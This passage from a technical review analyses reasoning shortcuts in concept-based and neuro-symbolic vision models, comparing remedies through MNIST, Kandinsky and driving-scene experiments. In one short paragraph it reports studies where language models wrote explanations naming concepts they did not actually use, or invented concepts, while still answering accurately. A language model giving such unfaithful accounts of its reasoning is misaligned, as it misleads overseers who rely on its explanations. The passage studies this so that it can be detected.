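The Kandinsky results suggest that the method missed a good deal of the information in CLIP's activations. CLIP's concept score was 32%, about what guessing would achieve, since each colour and each form has three possible values. Yet the classifier on top of CLIP had a label F1 of 99% on a task whose labels depend only on colours and forms. It could hardly have done that if the activations contained no usable information about colours or forms.

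### Vision-language models as annotators

CLIP can also supply the concepts themselves. It is a vision-language model, trained on images and text, so a developer can write "the object is orange" and measure how well the description matches each picture. These scores then replace human annotations in a concept-bottleneck model. Some designs instead use a model such as Grounding DINO, which locates described objects in an image, to check whether the concept is present.

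*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested three such designs on three datasets. LaBo feeds CLIP's scores straight into the inference layer, label-free CBM trains a new concept extractor to reproduce those scores, and VLG-CBM trains one on Grounding DINO's outputs. All three designs used the concept list from the human annotations, so a bad choice of concepts couldn't explain a bad result.

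The team found that the pretrained models' annotations could differ considerably from human ones, even when experts wrote the descriptions. The final labels were often right although the concepts were poor, and label performance did not correlate strongly with concept quality.

They also measured leakage, where a concept's score contains information about the label that is unrelated to the concept. In their example, a model that classifies celebrities as male or female raises its score for "young" when the name of a basketball team appears. To detect leakage, they ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. They then trained one classifier on the true values of the least correlated concepts and another on the predicted scores for the same concepts, and repeated this as they added more concepts. If the classifier trained on predicted scores is more accurate, those scores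 must contain extra information about the label. A model can therefore have high concept accuracy and still rely on information that its concepts don't describe.

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between human and machine annotations. Models that rely on annotations from vision-language models predict labels about as well as those trained on human annotations, or better, but their concepts can be substantially less accurate. However, few applications have human annotations.

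Their own method uses only CLIP's embedding of each image, the list of numbers that represents it, and not CLIP's scores for how well each description fits the image. An expert annotates the concepts in a small share of the images. For a new image, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts each concept from the annotated images, giving the most weight to those with similar embeddings. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A linear layer then predicts the label.

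With annotations for as little as 1% of the data, this method predicted concepts more accurately than the designs that relied on vision-language models alone. The team tested it on four datasets and repeated the comparison with DINOv3, another pretrained vision model. CLIP's embeddings seem to separate many concepts that its text matching identifies poorly, which is easier to fix than if the embeddings lacked the information.

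These results come from particular vision models, all much smaller than the general-purpose systems of late 2026, and don't measure the error rates of those systems. Higher label accuracy in newer models wouldn't show that their concepts are correct, so a developer who uses one as an annotator still needs to compare a sample of its concepts with human judgements.

### Whether pretraining settles what the concepts mean

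Marconato and colleagues think it plausible that pretraining will make concepts less ambiguous. A model that has learned to match a huge number of images with captions has probably had to separate colours from shapes. They add that the evidence so far is a reason for caution.

Results on BDD-OIA show why pretrained features may not be enough. Bortolotti and colleagues tested models that received features from a pretrained vision system also trained on road scenes, but the models' concept scores were only 43% and 44%. Better concepts were possible, since DeepProbLog reached about 60% in earlier experiments on this dataset with pretrained features and concept annotations. A layer trained on top of pretrained features can connect the features for people to the "red light" output as easily as to the "pedestrian" output. Pretraining also needs to supply the concept names, as CLIP's text descriptions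 do, and those names can be unreliable. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to train the same neuro-symbolic model on the same labels with and without pretrained concept names.

Fine-tuning on labels alone could also undo concepts that a model learned correctly in pretraining. This is possible in theory because swapping concepts in a way that preserves every label leaves the training loss unchanged. But a model that starts with the right concepts and the right rules has few label errors to correct, so training may change it little. The risk is probably greater when the pretrained concepts are noisy and the model can reduce its label errors by changing what they mean.

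The closest evidence comes from continual learning, where small networks were given labels for even digits in the first task and then saw those digits again with only their sums as labels. By the end, the networks read only about half of all digits correctly. This makes the worry reasonable, but it doesn't test a pretrained model. Such a test would have to measure the model's concepts before and after fine-tuning, which the 2024 CLIP experiment couldn't do because CLIP stayed fixed.

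Language models raise a different problem because they can write out reasoning that names concepts they did not use. Marconato and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Stein and colleagues asked language models to list the concepts in an input and write a program that derives the answer from them. The models sometimes invented concepts that didn't match the input, yet achieved high accuracy. This is close to a reasoning shortcut, although no fixed set of rules causes it.

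Jiang and Bansal found in 2019 that models trained on questions requiring two facts often answered by matching keywords. A model asked which city in the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born in might pick Bloemfontein because of the words "Orange Free State", without identifying Tolkien. Jiang and Bansal also called this a reasoning shortcut, but here the model skips a step and may still have learned the concepts correctly.

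Neither finding directly shows that a written explanation names concepts the model ignored. The programs in the first study did use the invented concepts, and the second study was about how models find answers, not how they explain them. A direct test has to change the input. If a driving model writes that it stopped for a pedestrian, a developer can remove only the pedestrian from the image and see whether the model still stops. If it does, the pedestrian was not necessary for the decision. But the model could still stop because the scene contains another reason to, so the test needs scenes in which the pedestrian is the only reason.

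## Choosing a remedy and testing whether it worked

A developer who finds a shortcut can change the rules, the training data, the training objective or the architecture. Marconato and colleagues derived these four options from their counting formula. The formula shows which wrong readings a remedy should remove, but training results don't always match the theory.

### Changing the rules

The most direct remedy is to add a constraint that the wrong concepts would violate. This needs an expert who knows a suitable constraint, and sometimes every constraint that rules out the wrong concepts also rules out the right ones.

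A sensible constraint can also fail. In the driving example, a developer might add the rule that a light can't be red and green at once, hoping that frames of people crossing at a green light will expose the error. But the network can satisfy this rule by no longer reporting the green light in those frames, and the car still stops.

It is often easier to train one network on two tasks that share the same concepts. A wrong reading of the concepts remains possible only if it gives the right label on both tasks, so this has the same effect as joining the two sets of rules with "and". It requires a second set of labels, and it fails if both tasks treat the confused concepts alike.

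Marconato and colleagues tested this with sums and products. Their 1,680 training examples contained only three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The sums allow one shortcut, which reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products force the network to read 0 correctly, but it can swap 1 and 3, and it can read 2 as anything because 2 is only ever multiplied by 0. No wrong reading gets both the sums and the products right. These are the concept F1 scores over ten runs:

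| Training labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Sums and products | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The results fit the theory well. When trained on products alone, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never read a 2 correctly, which would give a score of about 75 if they read the other three digits correctly. All three architectures got at least 98% on the product labels, so a developer could not have detected the problem with the 2s from those scores.

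Products should also help on MNIST-EvenOdd, though the team didn't test this. The sum and product of two digits determine the digits but not their order. Each pair in that task shares a digit with another pair, which determines the order, so all 35 shortcuts would disappear.

### Changing the data

If a shortcut exists because some combinations are missing, adding the right combination removes it. Some combinations remove more shortcuts than others. In MNIST-EvenOdd, adding the single sum 0 + 1 = 1 removes all 35 shortcuts. Under these shortcuts, the network never reads a 0 or a 1 too low, so any error makes the sum too large. Adding 4 + 9 = 13 instead leaves five shortcuts, because the network can read 4 too high and 9 too low by the same amount.

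Finding the missing scenes can be difficult, since they may be rare or dangerous to film. Adding more combinations doesn't help when the rule itself is ambiguous, as with pedestrians and red lights.

Concept supervision works in both cases. It rules out every remapping that gets an annotated concept wrong in an annotated combination. Annotating every concept in every combination leaves only the correct mapping, but this takes a lot of work, and the rules often make it unnecessary. In MNIST-EvenOdd, annotating the 4s and 9s should be enough to determine the other eight digits. BEARS can help choose which concepts to annotate, and COOL can preserve what the network learned from the annotations when it trains on later tasks.

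Annotation fails when it leaves out combinations that the network can treat differently. If a developer annotates frames with only a pedestrian or only a red light, a network that processes the whole frame can still misread frames with both.

### Changing the training objective

Some remedies add a term to the training loss and need no annotations. One is a reconstruction penalty, which uses a second network, called a decoder, to rebuild the image from the predicted concepts and extra variables for style, such as the slant of the handwriting. If the first network labels both 3s and 8s as 3, the decoder lacks the information to determine which digit was in the image, so the penalty rules out merging distinct concepts in this way.

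The reconstruction penalty doesn't rule out swaps. If the model consistently uses "red light" for pedestrians and vice versa, the decoder can learn to draw a person for "red light". The penalty also assumes that the style variables contain no information about the concepts. If they do, the decoder can use them to draw the right digit even when the concepts are wrong. Reconstructing an entire street scene is much harder than reconstructing a digit.

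Marconato and colleagues give formulas for how many remappings remain when the training data is complete and the network can read any combination as any other. If m combinations share a label, the network can read them in mᵐ ways. With reconstruction, this falls to m!, the number of ways to reorder them. Annotating ν of the combinations reduces the two counts to mᵐ⁻ᵛ and (m − ν)!. Multiplying over all the labels gives the total. For the XOR of three bits, where each label has four combinations, the totals are:

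| Annotated combinations per label | Without reconstruction | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |

With reconstruction, the developer can rule out every incorrect reading by annotating six of the eight combinations, whereas all eight would otherwise be needed.

The entropy penalty is cheaper because it needs no decoder. For k concepts, it is

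penalty = 1 − (1/k) · Σ H(cᵢ)

Here H(cᵢ) measures how evenly the network uses the values of concept i over the data, scaled so that 1 means equal use and 0 means it always predicts the same value. The penalty makes the network less likely to merge many values into a few, but it doesn't strictly exclude any remapping.

This penalty suits digit tasks better than driving tasks. *Right for the Right Reasons* counts 116 frames with a person among the 16,080 training frames of BDD-OIA, or 0.7%. A network that detected people perfectly would have an H of about 0.06 for that concept, and so a penalty of about 0.94 out of a possible 1, while a network that reported a person in half of all frames would have a penalty of 0.

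### Changing the architecture

Disentanglement needs no annotations either, and it removed every shortcut in the experiments with complete data. In the driving example, a truly disentangled "red light" output could not depend on pedestrians, so only the correct interpretation would satisfy the stopping rule.

This is simple when each concept has its own image, as in MNIST-Addition, but much harder when all the concepts come from one photograph. A separate network for "red light" would still receive the pedestrian as part of its input, so the developer also has to restrict that input, for example by using an object detector to crop the photograph to the traffic light. The detector must already be able to recognise traffic lights.

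Disentanglement can also fail when combinations are missing. Every model in the next experiment used one network that read each digit separately, but shortcuts still appeared.

### The remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd

Marconato and colleagues tested reconstruction, entropy and annotation of the 4s and 9s on MNIST-EvenOdd, alone and together. In theory, annotation removes all 35 shortcuts, while reconstruction leaves one if the decoder has to rebuild each digit from the model's reading of that digit alone. The remaining shortcut shifts every digit by five, swapping 4 with 9, 0 with 5, and so on. The entropy penalty doesn't rule it out, because it uses all ten digits as evenly as the correct reading does.

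| Remedy | DeepProbLog, concept F1 | Semantic Loss, concept F1 | Logic Tensor Networks, concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Annotation | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and annotation | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and annotation | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

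No single remedy worked well for any architecture. Annotation was the most surprising failure, because it should have been enough on its own. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks would have scored far more than 0.1 or 0.2 if they had learned even the 4s and 9s, so training must have failed to fit the annotations themselves.

A likely reason is that leaving a shortcut makes the network's label predictions less accurate at first. If a network that reads 4 as 9 begins to read it correctly, it gets 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 wrong until it also changes how it reads 6 and 8. The entropy penalty probably helps by making the network less likely to settle on a few digits in the first place.

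The Semantic Loss, by contrast, scored 21.5 with annotation, about what a network would get by reading two of the ten digits correctly and the other eight wrongly. A separate layer predicts its labels, so their accuracy depends less on correcting those eight.

Label scores barely showed which remedies had worked. For Logic Tensor Networks, adding entropy to annotation raised concept F1 from 0.2 to 98.6 but label F1 only from 98.1 to 98.2. For the Semantic Loss, label F1 stayed between 99.3 and 99.6 whatever the remedy. Some remedies also interfered with learning the labels. Reconstruction alone lowered the label F1 of Logic Tensor Networks from 98.1 to 76.3.

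*Right for the Right Reasons* reports similar results from rerunning these remedies. Entropy and annotation together gave a concept F1 of 96% for DeepProbLog and 98% for Logic Tensor Networks, but only 31% for the Semantic Loss. With the entropy penalty alone, DeepProbLog still used only three of the ten digits, which the penalty was designed to prevent.

The combination is a good remedy for two of the three architectures, but it needs a lot of annotation. The rerun annotated every 4 and 9 in the training set, which is about 3,360 of the 13,440 digit images if the 16 pairs are equally common.

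### Prototypes from a few labelled examples

*Right for the Right Reasons* proposes a way to use far fewer annotations. Its method changes the concept extractor so that the names of the concepts stay tied to a few labelled examples:

1. The developer labels at least one image for each concept value, such as one image of each digit.
2. A network converts every image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The average embedding of the labelled images of a value is that value's prototype.
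3. For a new image, the model measures the squared distance from its embedding to each prototype, and gives closer prototypes a higher probability.
4. Training rewards the network for classifying any spare labelled images correctly and for concepts that satisfy the rules on the remaining data. The prototypes move as the network changes.

The probability of value c for an image with embedding z is

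p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖z − m_k‖²)

where m_c is the prototype of c and the sum covers all the possible values. If only 4 and 9 were possible, with squared distances of 1 and 3, the model would give 4 a probability of 88%.

The network would have to place most 4s near the labelled 9 and away from the labelled 4 to classify them as 9s. This is difficult if the labelled 4 looks like the others, because changes that move the other 4s tend to move it too. An ordinary network doesn't tie the output "4" to a particular image unless the developer adds a separate loss for the labelled examples.

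The paper also proves that the method rules out as many shortcuts as annotating every occurrence of the labelled values would. The proof assumes that all images of a value lie closest to the same prototype, which is most of what a developer would want to establish. This assumption may not hold for pedestrians, who can be near, far away or half hidden.

The paper also proves that prototypes close to an image have more influence on how training moves the image's embedding, and presents this as a difference from standard networks. This explanation is less convincing, because the formula for p(c | x) is equivalent to a linear layer followed by a softmax, which has the same property. The method differs from a standard network in that the labelled images determine the layer's weights.

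The team compared three versions of each architecture over ten runs. One had no annotations. Another trained first on the labelled images and more than 150 altered copies of them, such as rotated or shifted digits, and then on the main task. The last used prototypes, with one labelled image per digit on MNIST-EvenOdd and nine labelled shapes on Kandinsky. The table gives concept F1 in per cent:

| Architecture | EvenOdd, none | EvenOdd, pretrained | EvenOdd, prototypes | Kandinsky, none | Kandinsky, pretrained | Kandinsky, prototypes |
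|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 4 | 55 | 96 | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Semantic Loss | 4 | 42 | 98 | 20 | 90 | 92 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 5 | 39 | 95 | 22 | 90 | 90 |

On handwritten digits, ten labelled images gave about the same concept quality as combining the entropy penalty with thousands of annotated 4s and 9s. The method also worked for the Semantic Loss. On Kandinsky, prototypes added little to concept quality beyond pretraining, probably because the shapes look similar, but they raised DeepProbLog's label F1 from 80% to 99%.

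Repeating the training on labelled images before every pass through the data gives a stronger baseline, which narrows the gap on digits. Concept F1 reached 94% for the Semantic Loss and 81% for DeepProbLog, but only 19% for Logic Tensor Networks. A developer who can't change the architecture might try this baseline first.

The results on real driving scenes are much weaker. The team annotated 126 frames of BDD-OIA with all 21 concepts. Prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 8% to 16%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network used more combinations of concepts, but mostly the wrong ones. Label F1 fell from 61% to 41%. The paper counts this as a success against shortcuts, but a model with these scores would be of little use for driving.

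The difficulty is partly that many concepts are rare, and the architecture may add to it. The model had a separate extractor for each concept, but every extractor received the same summary of the whole frame, so the one for red lights could still respond to pedestrians.

The method also depends on an example of every value. If a value has none, the model starts its prototype at a random point near the average of the known ones. On Kandinsky, leaving out the examples for one value lowered DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 94% to 65%, and leaving them out for two lowered it to 42%.

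### Rules as a matrix

Takemura and Inoue changed how the training loss measures broken rules. Their method, matrix-based differentiable logic programming, gives every basic statement, such as "this image is a 6", a truth value between 0 and 1. Each row of a matrix represents one rule and marks the statements that the rule uses. Matrix multiplication then evaluates all the rules at once, and training can use the result to adjust the network.

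A constraint becomes a rule whose conclusion is "violation", which training tries to keep at 0. If the constraint forbids n statements from being true together, with truth values w₁ to wₙ, then

violation = max(0, w₁ + … + wₙ − (n − 1))

The loss is −ln(1 − violation). In the experiment where the classifier has no labelled 6s, the constraint forbids reading an image as a 9 when it is upside down unless the network also reads it as a 6 the right way up. If p₉ and p₆ are the probabilities of these two readings, the violation is

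max(0, p₉ + (1 − p₆) − 1) = max(0, p₉ − p₆)

Suppose p₉ is 0.2 and p₆ is 0.05. With the matrix method, raising p₆ reduces the violation as much as lowering p₉ by the same amount. A method that multiplies probabilities would instead measure the violation as p₉ × (1 − p₆). Lowering p₉ then reduces the violation almost five times as fast as raising p₆, so training mostly teaches the network not to predict a 9. This difference could explain why the network trained with the matrix method learned to recognise a 6.

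Takemura and Inoue give a stronger explanation, that the network can satisfy the constraint only by classifying the digit. The formula doesn't support this, because a network that never detects an upside-down 9 has a violation of 0 however it classifies the 6s.

They also reversed the task by removing the labels for 9s instead of 6s, and tested both versions on the USPS digits. The table gives the share of the missing digit that each method recognised, averaged over ten runs:

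| Method | 6s, MNIST | 6s, USPS | 9s, MNIST | 9s, USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix method | 92.3% | 42.4% | 65.6% | 19.4% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.7% | 56.6% | 96.2% | 10.7% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 7.8% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog, NeurASP and Semantic Loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The matrix method and DeepStochLog clearly did better than the others, and part of the improvement carried over to new handwriting. DeepStochLog recognised more of the missing digits than the matrix method in three of the four tests, so the matrix isn't essential. On ordinary MNIST-Addition, the matrix method recognised 88.5% of the digits correctly, compared with 91.7% for a version that multiplied truth values.

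The method doesn't resolve an ambiguous rule, as its score on the original four sums of MNIST-Half showed. Including 0 + 2 in the training set removes the shortcuts in theory, but when only one of 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 was added as well, digit accuracy was still 80% or 82%.

The rules printed for this experiment are also puzzling, because the one for a sum of 5 accepts only a 2 followed by a 3. That rule would tell the network which digits it was seeing, leaving no shortcut. The score of 41.1% on the original sums suggests that the program used in the experiment accepted other pairs too. If it accepted every pair with the right sum, and scored each pair by multiplying the probabilities of its digits, the violation would be 1 minus the probability of the correct sum. The loss would then be the same as DeepProbLog's, and it would be hard to attribute DeepProbLog's score of 0.2% on this task to its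 treatment of the rules.

### Whether the remedies help on new inputs

Almost all of this evidence is about concepts on familiar data. *Right for the Right Reasons* describes the test pairs in MNIST-EvenOdd as out-of-distribution, but its results contradict this. DeepProbLog with the entropy penalty got 99% of the sums right while classifying about 1% of the digits correctly, which no shortcut for this task could do on unseen pairs.

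| Remedy | Best result on familiar data | Result on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Second task | Concept F1 of 98% to 99.8% on sums and products | No test |
| Added combinations | 99.5% of digits correct on MNIST-Half | No test on further combinations |
| Annotated concepts | With entropy, concept F1 of 88% to 98.6% for two architectures | Better on new combinations when COOL preserved the concepts |
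| Reconstruction alone | No improvement on MNIST-EvenOdd | No test |
| Entropy alone | Improvement for Logic Tensor Networks and on BDD-OIA | No test |
| Disentanglement | No shortcuts with complete data | No test |
| Prototypes | Concept F1 of 95% to 98% on MNIST-EvenOdd | No test |
| Matrix method | 92.3% of unlabelled 6s recognised | 42.4% on new handwriting |

None of these experiments tested a repaired network under a new rule. For digits, there is still good reason to expect the better concepts to carry over to new pairs in similar handwriting, because the networks classify each image separately. If DeepProbLog classifies 96.2% of digits correctly with all three remedies, it should get about 93% of new sums right. *rsbench* already includes the unseen pairs, so this estimate would be easy to check.

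The same argument doesn't apply to driving, where the network sees all the objects together. Better concepts on familiar street scenes may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

### A worked choice for the driving example

Suppose the developer wants the faulty driving network to distinguish pedestrians from red lights, and the training footage includes every combination of the two. Leaving green lights aside, a frame labelled "go" contains neither, so the network must read it correctly to predict the label. A frame labelled "stop" can contain a pedestrian, a red light or both, and the network can read each of these as any of the three and still predict "stop". That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible readings, including the correct one.

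| Remedy | Readings left | Can the network miss a pedestrian in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | yes |
| Reconstruction | 6 | yes |
| Annotate both concepts where only one is present | 3 | yes, beside a red light |
| Add emergency actions as a second task | 4 | no |
| Annotate pedestrians in every kind of "stop" frame | 4 | no |
| Also annotate red lights where there is a pedestrian | 1 | no |

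The last option is best if people have to label the footage. For each "stop" frame, the annotator records whether there is a pedestrian. If there isn't, the rule already implies a red light. If there is, the annotator also records whether the light is red. In the earlier sample of 100 frames, 40 were labelled "stop" and 15 of those had a pedestrian, so this would take 55 judgements instead of 200.

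Because pedestrians are so rare, the developer should look for extra frames that contain them. The entropy penalty is a poor choice for the same reason. Prototypes might reduce the number of annotations needed, but the results on BDD-OIA are a reason not to rely on prototypes.

A second task is better if suitable labels already exist. Recordings of ambulance drivers would show when they stopped in an emergency, and under the new rule that depends only on pedestrians. Training on these recordings would fix the "pedestrian" concept without anyone annotating it. The network could still report a nonexistent red light whenever it detected a pedestrian, which wouldn't affect its decisions under either rule but would make its explanations wrong.

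To check whether annotation worked, the developer should keep the emergency rule out of training and then apply it to the network's concepts on new frames. The original network should fail by driving on in every scene with a pedestrian, while the repaired one should stop. If the original network passes, the test doesn't detect the fault.

The frames should include one group showing pedestrians with a red light and another showing pedestrians without one. Testing 299 random examples would probably catch an error rate of 1%, but a network used on real roads must miss far fewer than one pedestrian in a hundred, so 299 examples are not enough.

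A rule for setting off again would test whether the network recognises red lights when a pedestrian is present, which the emergency rule can't do. Once the pedestrian has crossed, the car may go only if the light wasn't red, so the developer can apply this rule to the "red light" output from the earlier frame. If training included emergency actions, this rule is also the better test, because the network wasn't trained on it.

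Finally, the developer should exclude one kind of scene, such as pedestrians crossing at a green light, from both the training data and the annotations. If the repaired network passes the emergency test on familiar scenes but fails it on the excluded ones, it has learned to tell the two concepts apart only in the kinds of scene it was trained on.
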